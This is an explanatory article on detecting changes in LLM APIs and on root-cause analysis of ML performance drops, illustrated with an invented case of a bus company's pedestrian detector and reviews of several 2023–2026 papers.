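Users can thus tell from logs that an agent's behaviour changed and roughly when. To find the cause, the programmer could have repeated the same tasks in March at medium and high effort, which users can set. If high effort had restored the careful reading, the lower default would have been the likely cause. If it hadn't, the programmer could have run the tasks through the API with another harness to test whether Claude Code was at fault.

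### Detecting a change through the API

Researchers have developed cheaper tests for whether the model behind an API has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" again and again and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate with server load, so the method averages them over many requests. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the averages for token $i$ in two periods, the test statistic for $n$ tokens is:

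$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The researchers test whether $S$ is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the requests between the two periods many times and recomputing $S$ each time. This test could detect a single step of further training in models they had altered themselves. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

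The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one provider) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the endpoints was Anthropic's. The method requires an API that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned them.

A later method needs only the output. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which two tokens are tied for first place. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the network's scores for two tokens and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of the first is:

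$$p_1=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)/T}}$$

Suppose the scores are equal, so each token appears half the time, and a small change to the weights raises $z_1$ by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, $p_1$ rises only to 51%. At 0.01, it rises to 99%, so the second token almost disappears from the replies. On a prompt where the first token was already well ahead, the same change would make no visible difference.

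Such prompts are easy to find because rounding and variation between batches make exact ties common, though in theory they should almost never occur. The researchers send short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that don't always get the same reply. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched provider Together AI's public changelog, which showed that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

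Neither method could reliably have caught the faults of August 2025. The second sends 15 requests a day, so at an error rate of 0.8% it would reach a wrong server about once in eight days, and it counts only changes that last at least four days. A monitor of Anthropic's API should also have found nothing in the spring of 2026, when the changes were in Claude Code. That result would still have been useful, because a product that gets worse while the API stays steady suggests a fault in the harness. xAI had a similar problem in 2025, when the version of its model Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

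A test that finds a change doesn't show whether the provider altered the weights or the service. If the weights are public, a tester can run them on her own computer and compare the outputs with the provider's. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) did this for four Llama models at nine providers. Some providers' versions differed more from the original than a different language model would have. A difference has several possible causes, such as compressed weights or an error in how the provider chooses tokens. The tester can imitate each one on her own copy and see which reproduces the provider's outputs.

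*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could try to defeat such a test by recognising the test prompts and answering only those with the correct model, or by mixing outputs from the correct model and a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) examines how well several tests detect a compressed model that handles only part of the traffic.

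For models with secret weights, an outsider has no reference copy and depends on the provider for an explanation. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details.

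## How is a full root-cause analysis carried out?

The purpose of a root-cause analysis is to find something to correct so that a failure doesn't recur. A sensible order is to confirm the failure, compare the conditions before and after it began, rank the possible causes, test the most likely ones by changing them, examine the network for the cause of anything still unexplained, make the repair, and check that the failure stays away. The quick checks come first because they can make the slower ones unnecessary. If the labels are wrong, a team that retrains its network before checking them may spend months on the wrong repair.

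In an invented example, a bus company uses cameras and a neural network to detect pedestrians and warn drivers, and labellers check a sample of the recorded images every month. In September the detector missed 120 of the 2,000 pedestrians in the sample, or 6%. In November it missed 308 of 2,200, or 14%.

### Confirming the failure

The difference of 8 points has a standard error of about 0.9, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. (People in the same image are not independent cases, which makes the true uncertainty somewhat larger.)

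Next the team checks the measurement. A new contractor labelled the November images, so the team has the September labellers relabel them. They find that 50 of the missed "pedestrians" were people sitting in parked cars, whom the old rule did not count. Without them, the detector missed 258 of 2,150 pedestrians, or 12%. The change in labelling therefore accounts for 2 points of the apparent 8-point drop in performance.

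Poor records can also hide failures. According to Jalopnik, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

### What changed?

The team first compares the file of weights on the buses with the September version. The two are identical, so nobody has altered the network. Then it compares the conditions:

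| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians seen in the dark | 20% | 50% |
| Miss rate by day | 4% | 4% |
| Miss rate in the dark | 14% | 20% |
| Overall miss rate | 6% | 12% |

With September's miss rates and November's share of darkness, the overall miss rate would have been 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 14% = 9%. Longer nights therefore account for 3 points, and the other 3 came from the detector doing worse in the dark than before. The company might have noticed the seasonal effect sooner if it had compared November with the previous November.

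A camera update may explain the rest. Maintenance records show that the north depot installed it in October, raising the maximum exposure in dim light from 10 to 30 milliseconds. In November, that depot's buses encountered half of the night-time pedestrians and missed 24% of them. The south depot's buses, which did not have the update, missed 16% of theirs.

### Ranking suspects automatically

Two depots are easy to compare by hand, but thousands of devices with dozens of recorded attributes are not. Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023), in *Nazar*, automate the ranking for image classifiers on phones and other mobile devices. Nobody labels the images there, so Nazar flags an image as "drifted" when the network's highest class probability is below 0.9. Each device sends the flag to a central log, along with attributes such as the weather and location. The paper explains the method with five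 log entries:

| Device | Weather | Location | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | No |
| 21 | Clear | New York | Yes |
| 21 | Snow | New York | Yes |
| 42 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

Nazar computes four numbers for every set of up to three attributes. For snow, they are:

- Occurrence, the share of entries with snow, is 0.4.
- Support, the share of flagged entries that have snow, is 0.67.
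- Confidence, the share of snow entries that are flagged, is 1.
- The risk ratio divides that confidence by the share of flagged entries without snow, which is one third, and so equals 3.

A set remains a candidate if these numbers are at least 0.01, 0.01, 0.51 and 1.1 respectively. Snow, New York and the combination of the two all pass.

The algorithm then removes duplicates. It ranks the candidates by risk ratio and merges "snow in New York" into the broader and higher-ranked "snow". After accepting snow as a cause, it changes the flags of all snow entries to "no" and recomputes the numbers for New York. Only one of the three New York entries is still flagged, which lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.33. This is below the minimum, so Nazar discards New York.

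The researchers tested this on animal photographs with artificial rain, snow and fog, in eight combinations. They scored how well Nazar's image groups matched the true causes, with 1 as a perfect match. Nazar scored 1 in seven combinations and 0.874 when snow was the only cause. The analysis took 46 seconds on average.

Nazar then adapts a separate version of the network to each cause, without labels, by making its predictions more confident on the affected images. In a test with clean images and 16 kinds of image corruption, in which the researchers supplied the correct causes, these versions were 61.5% accurate, compared with 42.4% for a single network adapted to all the images and 38.7% for the original network. A correct diagnosis mattered because the version adapted to fog was right on only 16.4% of images with other corruptions.

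Hao and colleagues call the relabelling step a counterfactual analysis, but it changes only log entries. It attributes every flag on a snowy day to snow, so it would erase the evidence for a second cause that acted mainly on such days. It also can't separate attributes that always occur together. In the example, phone 21 and New York get identical scores because that phone is the only one there. The researchers acknowledge that a cause missing from the log, such as lenses from one manufacturer, would need manual investigation. Low confidence is also not the same as error, and when a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no marked object whose confidence can be checked.

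### Testing the leading suspect

The bus company's records have the same limitation. Every north bus had the update and no south bus did, so badly lit northern streets might have caused the misses attributed to the update. The team therefore restores the old exposure limit on a random half of the north buses for a month. In the dark, these buses miss 18% of 2,000 pedestrians, while the other north buses still miss 24% of 2,000.

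The update thus adds about 6 points to the miss rate in the dark, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 8.5. The remaining 2 points of the gap between the depots have some other cause, perhaps the streets. Since the update affected half of the night-time pedestrians, and those were half of all pedestrians, it raised November's overall miss rate by 6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 points. This is the account so far:

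| Source of the rise | Points |
|---|---|
| New labelling rule | 2 |
| More darkness | 3 |
| Longer exposure | 1.5 |
| Unexplained | 1.5 |
| Total | 8 |

With September's share of darkness, the same update would have lowered performance by only 0.6 points. A Shapley division would average over the possible orders, but the company doesn't need an exact division to decide whether to reverse the update.

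### Looking inside the network for what is left

Without the update, the miss rate in the dark would have been 17% in November (the average of 18% and 16%), compared with 14% in September. The September figure came from only 400 pedestrians and has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Before searching for a cause, the team labels 4,000 more night-time pedestrians from each month, and both months' miss rates stay the same.

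The team now groups the misses by the network's activations, using images taken with the short exposure. One cluster consists mostly of people under umbrellas. Umbrellas appear with 30% of all the people the detector missed but only 12% of those it found, a difference that can't be explained just by umbrellas being common in November.

People open umbrellas when it rains, and rain also wets the lens and makes the road reflect. To separate the umbrella's effect from the rain's, employees cross in front of a parked bus on a dry night, 200 times with an open umbrella and 200 times without. The detector misses them 66 times with the umbrella and 28 times without. The umbrella therefore causes misses even without rain.

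In November's night images, 15% of people had umbrellas, and the detector missed 34% of those people and 14% of the others. This gives a miss rate of 0.15 × 34% + 0.85 × 14% = 17%, which accounts for the whole remainder. September's night images had no umbrellas. Labellers can easily see the people under the umbrellas, so the images contain enough information to detect them. A search of the training data finds hardly any umbrellas at night.

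### Is the remainder the model's fault?

Had the team stopped after accounting for darkness, it could easily have put the remaining 3 points down to a deteriorating model. A procedure for banks does something close to this. Wang (2026), in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, starts from a drop in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which measures how well a credit model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. If $F_1(t)$ and $F_0(t)$ are the shares of defaulters and repayers with a score of at most $t$, it is the largest gap between them:

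$$KS=\max_t|F_1(t)-F_0(t)|$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Resample the data many times to get a 95% interval for the percentage change in KS. Continue only if the whole interval lies below a limit, which is −20% in the simulations.
2. Set aside products that only one period has, and reweight the old borrowers to match the current mix of products. Stop if the remaining drop is within the limit.
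3. Reweight the old borrowers again so that their other characteristics match too, and apply the same limit.
4. Treat any drop that still exceeds the limit as "model-related degradation", and consider recalibrating or rebuilding the model.

Wang tested the first three steps in simulations. In one, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75%, and KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained nearly all of the drop. In another, KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%, but reweighting gave 75.4%, so a change in borrowers did not explain the drop and the analysis moved on to the last step.

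Wang describes the second simulation as genuine model decay, but it changed the data by moving the scores of good and bad borrowers closer together. A real model with fixed weights would show the same pattern if borrowers with the same characteristics began to behave differently, which is concept shift. Wang lists this shift among the possible sources of the remainder, but the name "model-related degradation" may still lead a bank to look for a defect in the model.

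The remainder also includes estimation error. In the second simulation, the borrowers' characteristics had the same distribution in both periods by construction, so a classifier trained to tell the periods apart should have had an AUC of about 0.5 on fresh data. Its AUC was 0.644, probably because it had fitted noise. The reweighting relied on this classifier.

The limits between steps can also end an investigation too early. If KS falls from 60% to 39%, reweighting by product might explain 12 of the 21 lost points. The remaining fall, from 48% to 39%, is a relative drop of 18.75%. This is within the 20% limit, so the bank stops with 9 points unexplained.

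Broken data can look like concept shift too. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. If a database join fails, the model may receive zero listening activity for people who listen every day. These people are less likely to leave than real non-listeners, so the relation between recorded activity and leaving changes even though subscribers are behaving as before.

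The researchers used reweighting to estimate the model's F1 score in both situations. When inactive users really became more common, the estimate was off by 0.01. When the researchers instead set the activity of a random half of the users to zero, it was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change. Under Wang's procedure, a bank with such a fault might rebuild a sound model when it should repair the join.

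A remainder may thus include unrecorded conditions, concept shift, data faults and estimation error, even if the weights have not changed. In the bus case, the 3 points came from a camera setting and from umbrellas that nobody had recorded. The network's weakness with umbrellas was real, but it already existed in September. Until someone has tested a cause, "unexplained" is the more accurate label. Leest and colleagues did not establish why their model's performance dropped sharply in one week, when the share of people leaving the service nearly doubled.

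### Which repair fits the diagnosis?

Each repair needs its own evidence:

| Diagnosis | Repair | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The labels or the scoring changed | Correct the measurement | The drop shrinks when one rule applies to both periods |
| A setting, data pipeline or service is at fault | Restore it | Performance recovers with the same weights |
| The input lacks the information | Change the sensor | People fail on the same input, and a trial with the new sensor succeeds |
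| No affordable repair works well enough | Restrict the operational design domain (ODD) | The system fails under the condition but reliably recognises it in time |
| The training data has too few examples | Add data | Retraining with more such examples helps, with the total amount held fixed |
| The network learned the examples badly | Alter the network | Another design does better with the same data, over several training runs |
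| The correct answers changed | Retrain on new answers | The same inputs now have different correct answers |

Restricting the ODD requires only a change to the documents, but drivers will still encounter fog. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's software did not recognise the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before impact, so a rule against using it in such conditions would have depended on the driver's own judgement.

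Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, formalise the choice between changing a system and changing what its makers promise. Their framework, REAL, uses a notation from requirements engineering:

$$D,S\models R$$

The system $S$ is meant to satisfy the requirement $R$ whenever the assumptions $D$ about its surroundings hold. A failure within the intended domain is a counterexample, so the engineers have to revise $S$, $R$ or $D$. They set aside failures in unrealistic or out-of-scope scenarios, which REAL calls spurious.

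The researchers applied REAL to a simulated car that brakes when the detector YOLOv5 finds a pedestrian. They varied the pedestrian's size, distance, direction and clothing, then added fog at a setting of 50%. The detector consistently missed children, with or without fog. Bright clothing led to late braking for an adult in at least one case. From these failures, the researchers identified three obstacles to the requirement: small size, poor contrast and poor visibility. They then tried several repairs:

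| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger network | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training on 50 failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures persisted |
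| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

They also revised the requirements, adding explicit visibility limits, thresholds for confidence and processing time, and graded braking guarantees for uncertain detections.

The extra training data is the most convincing repair, though the evidence is thin. The original fog test had only five runs for each type of pedestrian. If the retest was equally small, five successes would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers blame the larger network's late braking on its slower processing, but the difference was 1.6 milliseconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 centimetres, so something else probably delayed the braking. They don't report how often the gentle braking rule made the car brake unnecessarily. No drivers, pedestrians or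 other stakeholders took part, so the study doesn't test how people would agree on revised requirements.

When several faults are present, the one causing the largest disturbance isn't always the one to repair first. Leest and colleagues estimate each fault's "repair gain", which is like a condition's removal benefit but measured over a whole batch of data. They reproduce the current faults on older, labelled data, then remove one and measure the improvement. In one week, a failed join affected many users, but repairing it would hardly have helped. Correcting a changed payment code would have helped most. In another week, updating out-of-date activity data lowered the F1 score because the model then missed more of the people who left. The researchers knew where these faults were because they had introduced them, but an engineer normally doesn't know this.

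The bus company restores the short exposure on every bus, a repair that the randomised test supports. It also replaces some training images with night-time images of people under umbrellas, keeping the total number of images the same.

### Checking that the failure does not return

The team has to test the retrained network on new images taken under the conditions that triggered the failure. A dry June without complaints would be little evidence that the network now detects people under umbrellas. On new rainy nights, it misses 16 of 100 people under umbrellas. So few misses would be extremely unlikely if its miss rate were still 34%. The team also checks the other conditions, since extra training on one difficult situation can harm performance elsewhere, as it did with TaxiNet. The miss rate is still 4% by day and 14% for people without umbrellas at night.

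With November's share of darkness and umbrellas, the overall miss rate is now about 9%, still above September's 6% because neither repair improved the detector in ordinary darkness. If the company needs 6% all year, it has to investigate the misses in darkness separately, starting with whether people can find the missed pedestrians in the night images.

A new network can also perform worse in service than the old one. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes retraining only when there is evidence of a change, enough labels and a measured loss of performance. Each new model then goes through a two-stage trial release, and the old model is restored if the new one does worse. The trial release is meant to catch faults such as retraining on corrupted data.

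The policy did not consistently beat simpler ones on 13 data streams. When retraining counted the same as one wrong prediction, leaving out the trial release improved the net result on 11 of them. But that calculation counts every error equally, so it is a poor guide for a system that can kill someone by missing one pedestrian. The bus company should try the new network on a few buses first and keep the old one ready. It should also repeat the umbrella crossings, at night and with moving buses, before every new network or camera update, because another change to the exposure could bring the blur back.
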